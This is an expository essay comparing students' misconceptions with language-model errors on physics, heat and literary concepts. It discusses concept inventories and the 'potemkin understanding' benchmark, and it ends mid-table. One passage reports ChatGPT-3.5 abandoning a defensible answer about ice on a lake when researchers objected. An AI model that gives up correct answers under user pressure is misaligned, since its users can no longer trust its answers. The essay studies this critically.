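Finally, Taber looked for cases where Tajinder applied more than one principle to the same example, and found them in his explanations of the oxygen and hydrogen molecules. Without this overlap, a single rule with two parts could have described Tajinder's answers, such as full shells for salt and forces for metals.

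These tests matter because Tajinder would do badly on a simpler one. The studies of force tried to match each child to a single meaning, and someone who switches between three coherent principles may not match any one meaning well. A researcher would then conclude that he has only fragments. Some of the children in those studies may have been like Tajinder, but one interview per child isn't enough to tell. Language models can also switch between frameworks, so an interviewer who finds conflicting answers should check whether each group of answers follows a rule.

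The opposite danger is that having more principles to choose from makes it easier to find a fit, as with the haiku rules. Taber warns against splitting up someone's remarks until they match the available categories. Taber's tests show that Tajinder kept returning to each principle, but they do not predict which one he would use next.

The oxygen molecule is also an easy example, because all three principles imply that the atoms will bond. Only Tajinder's reasons revealed that he had more than one principle. He would have to choose between them for an ion such as Na⁷⁻, which is stable if stability depends on having eight outer electrons but extremely unstable if it depends on repulsion. Taber also points out that to a chemist the explanations by energy and by forces are not really independent, because the forces determine the energy. Tajinder therefore had one alternative conception and two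 parts of the canonical one that he had not connected.

He is only one student, and Taber describes him as unusually confident and articulate. More than twenty long interviews about bonding may also have encouraged him to look for further explanations. Still, one case is enough to show that a person can give conflicting explanations without having a jumble of unrelated ideas.

Taber interviewed Tajinder again some years after the course. Full-shell explanations, which Tajinder had come to use less often during the course, dominated his answers again.

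## Three chatbots interviewed about heat and temperature

Taber needed many interviews to establish that Tajinder had three explanations. A written test that asks for reasons as well as answers is quicker, and researchers can follow it up with an interview about the mistakes. Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş (2026), in *Examining chatbot-generated responses on heat and temperature*, did this with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. They published the study in January 2026 but ran it in November 2023. All three chatbots are long obsolete, so their scores are no guide to current models. The method, including the parts that didn't work, is more interesting than the scores.

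### Twenty questions with four tiers

The test covers three quantities that are easy to confuse. An object's temperature depends on the average energy of motion of its particles. Its internal energy is the total energy of all the particles, so a bathtub of warm water has far more than a cup at the same temperature. Heat is energy that passes from one object to another because their temperatures differ.

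Most of the 20 questions describe an everyday situation, and between them they probe seven misconceptions:

- The skin is a good thermometer.
- A temperature of 40°C is twice as high as 20°C.
- Equal amounts of heat bring different substances to the same final temperature.
- Heat and temperature are the same thing.
- The temperature of a mixture of two liquids is the sum of their temperatures.
- Anything that receives heat gets warmer, and anything that gives off heat gets cooler.
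- Woollen clothes give heat to the wearer.

One question describes a refrigerator containing different amounts of cheese, olives, eggs and apples, which have been there so long that they no longer exchange heat with anything. It asks what is certainly the same for all of them. The right answer is their temperature, and the wrong options include their internal energy. In the four tiers, the respondent chooses an answer, rates their confidence in it, gives a reason in their own words, and rates their confidence in the reason.

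The reason serves the same purpose as the "Why?" in Osborne and Gilbert's interviews. Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş counted a response as a misconception only if both the answer and the reason matched it. They called a right answer with a misconceived reason a false positive, and a misconceived answer with a right reason a false negative. They classified responses with any other mistake as lack of knowledge. The two researchers classified the responses separately and agreed on 115 out of 120.

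Test designers add confidence ratings to distinguish people who are sure of a wrong idea from people who are guessing. But the chatbots chose "sure" or "certainly sure" every time, whether their answers were right or wrong, so the researchers left the ratings out of the scoring.

### The same test, six days later

After the first round, the researchers gave the chatbots texts written to correct the misconceptions. Each text poses a question, describes the mistaken idea and why people believe it, explains the science, and applies it to familiar situations. The one on heat and temperature, for example, follows a cold bottle of water as it warms in a kitchen. In an earlier study, these texts had corrected five of the seven misconceptions in trainee physics teachers.

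Six days later, the chatbots took the test again. The table shows how many of the 20 responses fell into each category in the first round and then in the second.

| Category | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 5, then 10 | 18, then 18 | 10, then 11 |
| Misconception | 2, then 0 | 1, then 1 | 0, then 0 |
| False positive | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 2 |
| False negative | 3, then 1 | 0, then 0 | 2, then 1 |
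| Lack of knowledge | 10, then 9 | 1, then 1 | 7, then 6 |

(The paper's running text calls ChatGPT-3.5's three false negatives false positives, but its question-by-question results show which they were.)

The researchers think the texts may have helped but acknowledge other possible causes. No chatbot took the test twice without the texts, so the gains can't be compared with ordinary variation between attempts. Bard's results give some idea of how large that variation could be. Its number of scientific responses rose by only one, but seven of its 20 responses changed category, including two that were no longer scientific. ChatGPT-3.5 also had seven changes, but five were gains and none were losses, which looks more like a real improvement.

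Even so, it probably wasn't a lasting one. The researchers chose the interval partly because the chatbots' replies had suggested that corrections might take several days to have an effect. But chatbots are unreliable sources on how they work, and pasting a text into a chat does not retrain them. Each chatbot did everything in one long chat, so the correction texts may still have been part of its input in the second round, and it could have used them without having learned anything lasting. Its first-round answers may have been there too, so ChatGPT-4 may have been copying them when it failed the same two questions again.

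### Definitions and the refrigerator

On the refrigerator question, ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard both answered that the foods had the same internal energy. When the researchers asked them to define heat, temperature and internal energy, ChatGPT-3.5 gave good definitions, including that internal energy is the sum of the energies of the particles in a substance. This definition is enough to show the mistake, since a large piece of cheese has more particles than a small one. But when the researchers repeated the question, or asked the chatbot to draw a conclusion from its own definitions, its answers were inconsistent. Other researchers have since measured this gap between defining concepts and using them on a much larger scale.

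In its definitions, Bard wrongly wrote that the temperature of a system is "directly proportional to its internal energy". If the same proportion held for all objects, foods at the same temperature would have the same internal energy, as Bard had answered. The wrong answer may therefore have followed from this definition, but Bard had given a different reason, a muddled argument that the foods' total energy must stay constant. When the researchers supplied the correct definitions, Bard accepted them but still applied them inconsistently.

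ChatGPT-4 got the refrigerator question right, so its interview was about two toasted sandwiches, one with sausage and one with cheese. They start at the same temperature and give off the same amount of heat, so their internal energy must change by the same amount. In both rounds of the test, ChatGPT-4's response had matched the misconception that equal heat means equal temperatures. In the interview, it made a different mistake, saying that the sandwiches had the same internal energy because they had the same temperature. It accepted a correction but then failed to apply it to the sandwiches.

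The researchers may also have talked a chatbot out of a defensible answer. One question is about ice on a lake after the morning sun has heated it. The intended answer is that the ice's internal energy has increased, since ice can melt without getting warmer. ChatGPT-3.5 chose the option that the ice layer had lost mass, which would be true if some of the ice had melted and run off. The researchers presented evidence that the mass had no reason to decrease, and ChatGPT-3.5 replied that it could not make a definitive statement. They attributed this to the limited reasoning of language models, but it may just as well mean that the chatbot would drop any answer a user objected to.

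### Sandwiches, milk and olives

Kırbulut Güneş and Güneş conclude that ChatGPT-4's responses consistently reflected one misconception. This is true of the sandwich question, which ChatGPT-4 answered the same way in both rounds. But judging by the answer options, three questions in the test probe this misconception, and the scientific answer to all three is that the internal energies change by the same amount.

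| Situation | Answer that fits the misconception | ChatGPT-4, both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Water and milk receive the same heat from a stove | equal changes in temperature | lack of knowledge |
| Two sandwiches give off the same heat | equal changes in temperature | misconception |
| Cheese and olives give off the same heat in a refrigerator | equal temperatures | scientific |

Someone who thinks equal heat means equal temperatures should choose the temperature option every time. ChatGPT-4 gave a scientific response about the cheese and olives, although that question hardly differs from the one about the sandwiches. Its response about the milk is hard to interpret, because the researchers acknowledge that some responses they classified as lack of knowledge may be misconceptions. ChatGPT-4's answers were stable, or perhaps copied, but they do not follow this rule consistently.

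Another rule, that objects at the same temperature have the same internal energy, might fit the chatbots' answers better. All three treated objects this way at some point. They may have been overextending a true idea, because the internal energy of a fixed amount of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature. A good check of the rule is a test question in which a half-litre bottle and a 1.5-litre bottle of water both cool from 20°C to 4°C. One option is that their internal energies change by the same amount, as the rule implies. ChatGPT-4 gave a scientific response in both rounds, so it didn't follow this rule consistently either.

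ChatGPT-3.5 might have had a coherent alternative concept. Its responses about the bottles were classified as lack of knowledge both times, but the published results do not include which wrong option it chose. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for such concepts. The seven misconceptions come from studies of people, so a chatbot that followed some unfamiliar rule would get the same classification as one that was guessing. The interviewers could have learned more by asking about other cases in separate sessions. For example, they could have asked about a cup and a bathtub of water at the same temperature.

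### Early chatbots and student mistakes

Several other researchers noticed that chatbots made mistakes like those of students. Talanquer (2023), in *Interview with the Chatbot*, found "fascinating similarities" between the explanations given by chatbots and by people learning chemistry. Wheeler and Scherr (2023), in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, reached a similar conclusion using the Force Concept Inventory. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test whose wrong options are typically common misconceptions. Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023), in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, mention that some of ChatGPT's early errors resembled the "impetus" idea, which also underlies the force that students found in the golf ball.

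Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt's longer account, *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, reports that ChatGPT averaged 51 per cent on the force inventory. It scored 88 per cent on Newton's third law, that two objects exert equal and opposite forces on each other, but 19 per cent on his second, which relates force to acceleration. There were only four questions on each law.

The quoted answers seem more piecemeal than coherent. One question is about a hockey puck sliding at a steady speed on a frictionless surface when it receives a sudden sideways kick. In one response, ChatGPT added the two speeds, as students often do. In another, it treated the momentary kick as a lasting force that bent the puck's path into a curve. Asked about a rocket whose engine fires at right angles to its original path, it said the speed would stay constant, which would be right for a rocket circling a planet. Wheeler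 and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT mistook some questions for other familiar types. If so, its answers are weak evidence of how it used the word "force".

Many of these mistakes soon disappeared. West (2023), in *AI and the FCI*, compared two versions of ChatGPT on a modified Force Concept Inventory. ChatGPT-3.5 performed about as well as a typical student after one semester of university physics, and ChatGPT-4 performed close to the level of an expert. Kieser and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4 answered 22 of 23 questions correctly.

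### What newer models get wrong

Later models rarely fall for the classic misconceptions on standard text questions. *From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 50 multiple-choice questions about thermodynamics. The wrong options included common misconceptions, which the models routinely rejected on the more standard questions. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 82 per cent. *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics* (2025) tested o3 on a university exam that 90 students had taken, and o3 beat them all, according to *ThermoQA* (2026).

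The models that Geißler and colleagues tested averaged 32 per cent on diagrams, compared with 67 per cent on text. They also had trouble with sudden changes, often applying the formulas for slow processes even when the question made clear that the process was fast. For example, if you slowly squeeze an insulated gas of single atoms to half its volume, its absolute temperature rises by a factor of $2^{2/3}$, about 1.59. Doing it in a millisecond makes the gas hotter still, because of shock waves.

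The rule "treat every process as slow" is a better candidate for a coherent alternative than anything in the heat-and-temperature study, because it is short and predicts answers to new questions. But Geißler and colleagues describe it as a pattern across models and did not check whether any one model followed it throughout, so, like Taber's octet framework, it may be a composite.

Individual models do tend to repeat their wrong answers. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, screenshots of questions from 54 physics inventories. It scored between 76 and 88 per cent on three English-language inventories about heat and temperature. The researchers submitted every question three times independently. When all three answers were wrong, they were identical 53 per cent of the time,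 compared with about 6 per cent for random choices among four wrong options.

A repeated wrong answer need not come from a wrong concept, though. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 21 questions about relative motion that had never been online, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They asked each model every question 30 times in separate sessions around the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent and GPT-5.2 73 per cent, or about 85 per cent with its reasoning mode on. First-year physics students had averaged 62 per cent.

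In one question, a drone flies straight across a river as Alice passes on a boat. The drone moves faster relative to Alice than relative to someone sitting on a bridge, because the boat's motion adds a sideways component. About 84 per cent of the students got this right. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that it was impossible to tell without knowing the speeds.

Tufino and colleagues had asked the models to describe each picture before reasoning about it, and GPT-5.2 misread this one every time. It took the drone to be flying partly along the river, then applied the physics correctly to that misreading. Switching on the reasoning mode barely helped. An interviewer who saw only these answers might diagnose a firm misconception about relative motion.

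The descriptions also showed that some correct answers were lucky. On a question about a liquid on a slope, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 responses but chose the right answer every time.

Another of GPT-5.2's mistakes came from a single word. The English translation of one question used "comoving" where the Italian original has a phrase meaning "attached to the body", and GPT-5.2 got it wrong 97 per cent of the time. Its reasoning used a specialised meaning that "comoving" has in some treatments of relativity. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", GPT-5.2 got the question right 80 per cent of the time. In this case, a model did seem to use a word in a consistent sense that its questioners hadn't intended, although some physicists use the word that way.

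The chatbots' errors largely no longer resemble students' errors. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.2 got six questions wrong at least 40 per cent of the time, and its most common wrong answer differed from the students' on all six. Inventories built around students' misconceptions are therefore unlikely to be enough to find newer models' alternative concepts, if they have any. Follow-up interviews also have to happen quickly, because models can be withdrawn soon after release. In March 2026, Google withdrew the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Tufino and colleagues had tested, less than four months after releasing it.

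## Models that define a concept but misapply it

ChatGPT-3.5 could define internal energy but could not apply its definition to a refrigerator full of food. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven later models for the same failure. They call it "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages of Russian legend, which were only façades.

In the first example Mancoridis and colleagues give, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". It was then asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", and it answered no. Mancoridis and colleagues think that no person would give this combination of answers, and conclude that exams designed for people may not work on language models.

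### What an exam takes for granted

A game theory exam covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, yet examiners infer from it that a student understands game theory. Mancoridis and colleagues set out what would justify this inference:

1. Take a concept such as "haiku", and let $X$ be all the pieces of text that are relevant to it, including possible definitions and possible examples.
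2. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f: X \to \{0,1\}$, which assigns 1 to every text it treats as valid and 0 to every other text.
3. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct.
4. The set $F_h$ contains all the ways in which people interpret the concept. Any member other than $f^*$ is a human misunderstanding.
5. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of texts that exposes every human misunderstanding. If $f$ belongs to $F_h$ and agrees with $f^*$ on everything in $S$, then $f = f^*$.

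Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three of the ways described earlier: the canonical 5-7-5, the mistaken 5-8-5, and the patchwork of "three short lines about nature, or else 5-7-5". Then the 5-8-5 poem about a pond is a keystone set by itself, because people with the canonical concept reject it and everyone else accepts it. A longer test could easily be worse. For example, someone with the patchwork would pass a test made up of both 5-7-5 poems and the 5-8-5 poem about traffic, because they would judge all three correctly.

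Suppose a model treats any three-line poem with 17 syllables as a haiku. It correctly rejects the 5-8-5 poem, which has 18, so it passes the keystone test. It would also get all five of the original poems right, but it would wrongly accept a 7-5-5 poem. The keystone set misses this mistake because it was only meant to catch the two mistakes that people make.

Mancoridis and colleagues write $F_l$ for the set of interpretations that language models can have. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with $f^*$ on an entire keystone set but differs elsewhere. They conclude that keystone sets are a valid test for models if $F_l = F_h$. This condition is stronger than necessary, because it would be enough if every mistake models make were also one people make, even if people made others.

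The 17-syllable model has potemkin understanding because it follows a coherent alternative concept. A model that had memorised the answer to the keystone question and guessed everything else would also have potemkin understanding, but without any such concept. Finding a potemkin therefore does not show whether the model follows a rule of its own.

It is also hard in practice to know which questions a keystone set needs. Some people probably think that any 17 syllables will do, in which case the examiner needs another poem. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Mancoridis and colleagues give no way to prove that a keystone set is sufficient. Experienced teachers know many of the usual mistakes, but nobody has a complete list.

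The framework also gives each text one fixed verdict. A model that answers "yes" and then "no" to the same question has no single interpretation in this sense, unless the researcher adopts a convention, such as using its most common answer.

### 32 concepts and seven models

For their benchmark, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystones, on the assumption that a person who can clearly define a concept has understood it. They chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, and asked each model to define all 32. They judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. The models also had three kinds of task that required them to use the concepts:

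- **Classifying:** deciding whether an example is an instance. The literary examples included entries from poetry competitions too recent for the models to have seen in training. Economics PhD students wrote the games. The examples of biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generating:** producing an example that meets extra conditions. For instance, a model might have to illustrate a literary technique in a passage about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
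- **Editing:** changing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, such as by filling in the missing words of a haiku.

The "potemkin rate" is the proportion of these tasks that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. For classification tasks, the researchers doubled this proportion so that guessing would score 1, so the overall classification rate of 0.55 means that 27.5 per cent of the answers were wrong. They did not double the other two rates. The table gives all three as plain percentages of wrong answers.

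| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

All seven models were obsolete by late 2026, so these scores don't describe current models. The scores also don't rank the seven precisely, because each model generated only one example per concept, which leaves a standard error of about nine percentage points on its score for that task.

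Readers may find different figures elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall classification rate as 0.44 in the conference version of their paper, but this must be a mistake, because it is lower than the rate for any of the seven models. The LessWrong critic, who thinks the doubling only makes the numbers look bigger, tried to undo it by halving all three columns. Only the classification rates had been doubled, so the critic's figures for generating and editing are half what they should be.

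The doubling makes sense for a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest. A model that knew 45 per cent of the answers and tossed a coin for the others would get a rate of 0.55. But the doubling is poorly suited to a model with a coherent alternative concept. The 5-8-5 believer got four of the five poems wrong, which would be a rate of 1.6, much worse than the rate of 1 it would get by guessing. A rate well above 1 on some concept would have been a promising sign that a model was following a different rule. The published tables average over all the concepts in a domain, so we could miss a few such cases.

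Someone could look for these cases in the data the researchers have released. For each literary and game-theory concept, a model classified ten examples, half of them true instances. If a model answered by coin toss, a rule fixed in advance would match all ten answers about one time in a thousand.

### Wrong answers without wrong concepts

The results look different when broken down by domain. These percentages of wrong answers are simple averages across the seven models, with the classification rates converted back as before.

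| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

The models were best at classifying games but by far the worst at constructing them. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9 per cent of the games but failed 63 per cent of the tasks that required it to construct one, and Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all of these tasks. This suggests that the errors did not come mainly from misunderstood concepts, because then the domain with the most classification errors should also have had the worst generated examples.

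The most likely explanation is that the games were hard to construct. For example, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. To show that it could use this concept, a model had to invent a game with nine possible outcomes, exactly the required number of them Pareto optimal, and it might also have to make all the payoffs different. A student who understood the concept could make a mistake doing this. The conference version says responses were marked on whether they met the conditions, so a game that illustrated the concept but repeated a payoff when all had to differ presumably failed.

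One of the conditions is impossible to meet as worded. It requires a symmetric game in which all the payoffs, counting both players', are different numbers. In a symmetric game, payoffs depend on the strategies and not on who plays them. Whatever the first player gets in one outcome, the second player gets when they swap strategies, so every number appears at least twice. This problem affects only one of the nine game-theory concepts, and some prompts may have left the condition out, so it explains little of the 71 per cent.

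The haiku tasks have a similar problem. In one, GPT-4o had to supply the four missing syllables of a first line that ended in "man". Language models process text in pieces that often don't line up with syllables, so a model can state the 5-7-5 rule correctly and still miscount. An interviewer could test a model's use of the rule separately from its counting by supplying the counts and asking whether a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku.

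For the psychological biases, the answer key is doubtful. In one of the Reddit posts, a 19-year-old man describes a girlfriend who never lets him see her phone, and worries that he isn't good enough for her. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Three psychologists judged each post and the majority answer counted as correct, so a model that agreed with a lone dissenter was marked wrong. The LessWrong critic thinks that using Reddit posts at all "sounds like a joke". Messy real examples are arguably a good test of whether someone can use a concept, but the framework requires a single correct interpretation, which a majority vote doesn't guarantee.

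Some literary techniques raise the same difficulty. A slant rhyme pairs words whose sounds are similar but not identical. Two people can agree on this definition and still disagree about a particular pair of words, because the definition doesn't specify how similar the sounds must be.

None of this justifies offering "soft" as a rhyme for "out". GPT-4o also correctly explained that an uncle is the brother of a nephew's parent, but then answered incorrectly when asked whether a family of two brothers, their mother, her daughter and one brother's wife included an uncle and a nephew. None of these people could be another's nephew, so it's hard to blame the counting or the answer key for the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues picked their examples, so although such mistakes happened, we can't infer from the examples how often.

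### Can people use the concepts they define?

The 19-year-old knew that friction was slowing the bike but denied that it was a force, which suggests that people who know the right words can't always apply them. Mathematics educators have stronger evidence. Alcock and Simpson, in *Interactions between defining, explaining and classifying*, review several studies that compared students' definitions with their judgements about examples. In one study, pupils described a parallelogram correctly but seemed to classify shapes by how much they resembled a typical parallelogram.

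In another study, Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus asked students what a mathematical function is and which of several graphs and descriptions represented one. According to Stevens's *Concept Image*, the 1989 study covered 271 college students and 36 teachers. A function assigns to each member of one set exactly one member of another. Some people gave this definition but did not use it when judging the examples. Some people rejected examples because the graph had a gap or the function changed its character partway along, though the definition allows both. Vinner and Dreyfus used the term "compartmentalization" for having two potentially conflicting ideas and using them for different tasks.

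An earlier experiment by Alcock and Simpson is even closer to the potemkin benchmark. They asked new undergraduates which sequences of numbers were increasing, decreasing, both or neither, then repeated the task with the formal definitions in view. The students' answers still did not entirely fit the definitions, and some students' answers did not fit any single criterion. So a person can have a correct definition in front of them and still classify examples without following a consistent rule.

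The students' definitions were also worse than one might expect. For their later study, Alcock and Simpson recruited 132 first-year students at a high-ranking British university, who had learned the definitions four weeks before, and asked 105 of them to define or explain "increasing". A sequence is increasing if every term is at least as large as the one before it, or larger in the stricter version. Of the 89 answers that took a conventional form, only 11 fully specified which terms the condition applied to.

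Students also classified better if they had first thought about what the words meant, and giving their own definition or explanation helped more than reading one. Those who classified first gave worse definitions. Comparisons of people and models on these tasks should therefore use the same task order for both.

These findings rule out the claim that people who can define a concept can always use it. Such people may still misapply concepts less often than the models did. Mathematical sequences are harder than rhymes, and few people who could explain an ABAB scheme would offer "soft". But testing this requires people to take the benchmark, and Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group. In response to the concern that the tasks were too hard, they point to an appendix of mistakes they selected because people who understood the concepts would not make them.

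The LessWrong critic also wanted a human baseline, but guessed that people would get fewer than 20 to 30 per cent of the tasks wrong, and so accepted the results as at least some evidence that the models generalised poorly. The guess seems right for rhymes and family trees. People might well do no better than the models at inventing games with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, or at diagnosing people on Reddit.

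The formal argument has a gap without the strong claim. If people can define a concept they don't understand, then a definition isn't a keystone even for people. A model that defines a concept well and then misapplies it may be making the same mistake as some students, so its failure doesn't prove that models make a different kind of mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues partly allow for this in the conference version, where they would trust someone who could define a haiku "and provide a few examples". The other version mentions only the definition.

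The practical finding still holds. These models could usually define a concept, but this was poor evidence that they would apply it correctly. There is also reason to expect definitions to be less informative for models than for people. The definition of a haiku appears many times in training text, so a model may be able to reproduce it without being able to apply it to a new poem.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations, and the other calculates it from the formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$. On a particular test, the table gets 83 per cent right and the formula 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who thinks understanding consists in doing well on tests will prefer the table, but someone who treats test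 results only as evidence of understanding may prefer the formula, because it represents how distance depends on time. A model may have memorised its definition of "haiku", like an entry in the table. To find out, an interviewer has to ask about cases the model is unlikely to have memorised.

### Adding examples to the definition

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a correct definition alone is too little evidence of understanding. Teachers, for example, don't assume that a student understands the quadratic formula until they have seen the student use it a few times. The researchers therefore simulated larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions about it correctly, and they excluded models that did no better than chance.

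Models that had defined the concept correctly passed 19 per cent of the time, and those that had also made four correct classifications passed 40 per cent. The researchers describe the gain as modest, and models in the second group still usually made at least one mistake in the next ten questions.

But ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A model with a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would pass only 35 per cent of the time. A model that understood the concept could also fail because of a few debatable answers in the key.

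The models must have been reliable on some concepts and poor on others to reach the starting figure of 19 per cent. If their chance of being right had been 72.5 per cent on every question, they would have got ten in a row right only 4 per cent of the time. The four extra questions helped by filtering out many of the concepts on which the models were poor.

The simulation is also weak evidence of how well a carefully chosen set would work, because the extra questions were ordinary benchmark questions that nobody had picked to distinguish the correct rule from particular alternatives. In the haiku example, one poem that separated the three concepts was more useful than three poems that didn't. Choosing such questions requires some idea of which alternative rules to expect. Science educators can draw on decades of interviews for this, but no comparable record exists for language models, and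 their mistakes may change with each new version.

### From F = ma to F = mv

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes an experiment in which models failed in more than one way. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had to work out the laws of invented worlds from observations. In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity ($F = mv$) instead of mass times acceleration ($F = ma$). Mass times velocity is momentum, which some of the students interviewed about golf balls may have meant by "force".

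To pass, a model had to find the rules, formulate them properly and organise them well. Claude passed three of its five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini one. These are too few trials to rank the models, but the models failed for different reasons. In four of its five trials, Gemini went back to the canonical concept, $F = ma$, and applied it although the observations implied the other rule.

GPT-5.5 had the right rules in all five trials but failed three because its written account of them was redundant and disorganised. This is nearly the reverse of a potemkin, and marking GPT-5.5 only on its written account would have understated its grasp of the new rule.

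## Models that judge their own examples

A model that defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it might be following a rule of its own, or it might have no settled rule. One quick test is to ask the model to judge its own examples. The interviewer asks for an example of a concept, then starts a new session without the earlier conversation, shows the model that earlier answer, and asks whether it is an example of the concept.

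Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write a poem that way and later accept it as a haiku. An expert would reject the poem, but the person's two answers are consistent because they followed the same rule both times. Someone who writes by one rule and judges by another will reject their own poem. The interviewer can notice this without knowing what a haiku is, so the test needs no answer key and is easy to run on hundreds of concepts.

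However, agreement is not quite the same thing as coherence:

| Person | Writes | Later verdict | Do the answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the canonical concept | 5-7-5 | haiku | yes |
| Believes in 5-8-5 | 5-8-5 | haiku | yes |
| Writes by 5-7-5 but judges by 5-8-5 | 5-7-5 | not a haiku | no |
| Has the canonical concept but miscounts while writing | 5-8-5 | not a haiku | no |
| Says yes to everything | anything | haiku | yes |

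The person who miscounts looks incoherent, but the person who says yes to everything looks coherent. It still takes an answer key to tell the expert from the person who believes the pattern is 5-8-5.

### How often models reject their own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues ran this test on nine models, using the 32 concepts from their benchmark. Each model produced five instances and five non-instances of every concept, then judged each one in a separate query. As with the classification tasks, the researchers doubled the failure rate, so guessing gives an "incoherence" score of 1. GPT-4o had the worst score, 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best, 0.03, or about five contradictions in 320 examples. The overall score was 0.22, or a contradiction rate of 11 per cent.

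Asking for non-instances as well as instances prevents a model from doing well by always saying yes. A model that did so would contradict itself on every non-instance and score 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 on game theory, but it's hard to know why. It may have been guessing, given nearly every game the same verdict, or built faulty games and then noticed the faults. Separate scores for instances and non-instances would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the published scores combine them.

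Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' failures come partly from conflicting notions of the same idea. That explanation fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than the other models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, disagreed with the psychologists' majority verdict on 41 per cent of its judgements about biases in Reddit posts, but it never contradicted itself about its own 110 examples and non-examples. A coherent alternative concept would produce this combination, and so would a canonical concept if the model's own examples were clear-cut and the Reddit posts were not. To find out which concept DeepSeek-R1 has, someone would have to check whether a short rule predicts its verdicts on the posts.

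The researchers also used self-judgement to estimate how widespread misunderstandings are. When a model answered a question from a standard benchmark correctly, they had it write five related questions and answer them. It then graded its answers in separate queries. In one case, a model had to say how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then rejected that answer.

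If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection is wrong, so every disagreement reveals at least one mistake. A model may also accept a wrong answer, so the rate of disagreement is a lower bound on the rate of mistakes. To catch models that accept everything, the researchers also had each model insert a subtle error into its answer and grade the altered version. The overall rate was 31 per cent, or 0.62 after doubling.

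This is a lower bound on all mistakes, however, and some may not be misunderstandings of the concept. A model may make a calculation error, miss an error that it was told to make subtle, or fail to insert one. The results are also quite different from the incoherence scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lowest incoherence scores but the highest rate on this test, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-highest incoherence score and the lowest rate here. Neither number is a general measure of how coherent a model's concepts are.

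### Twelve ways to ask

Mancoridis and Hitzig expanded the idea into 12 tests, which they ran on ten models released between 2024 and late 2025. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reasoning, medicine, finance and other professional work. The model first named the concept that a question relied on, such as "Bayes' rule". It then produced something that used the concept, and later judged or answered what it had produced. This gave 3,951 test cases on 491 concepts. The tests fall into three families:

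- **Altered questions:** the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, such as "none of the above", and then has to choose that option.
- **Reasons:** the model answers a question and gives a reason that is sound, wrong or incomplete, as instructed. It then judges whether the answer and reason fit that description.
- **Examples and properties:** the model produces examples, non-examples or properties of a concept, and then checks them.

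Since guessing works better on some tests than on others, the researchers adjusted the scores. If $p$ is the proportion of cases in which the model agreed with itself and $p_0$ is the proportion expected from guessing, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

The adjusted score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" 77 per cent of the time when it should have. With five options, guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time, so Gemini's adjusted score is $(0.77 - 0.2)/(1 - 0.2)$, or 0.71. On a yes-or-no test, the adjusted score is 1 minus the incoherence score used in the 2025 study.

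The table gives the averages for the ten yes-or-no tests. Agreement means the model later confirmed that its output was what the researchers had asked for.

| What the model had to produce | Agreement (%) | Adjusted score |
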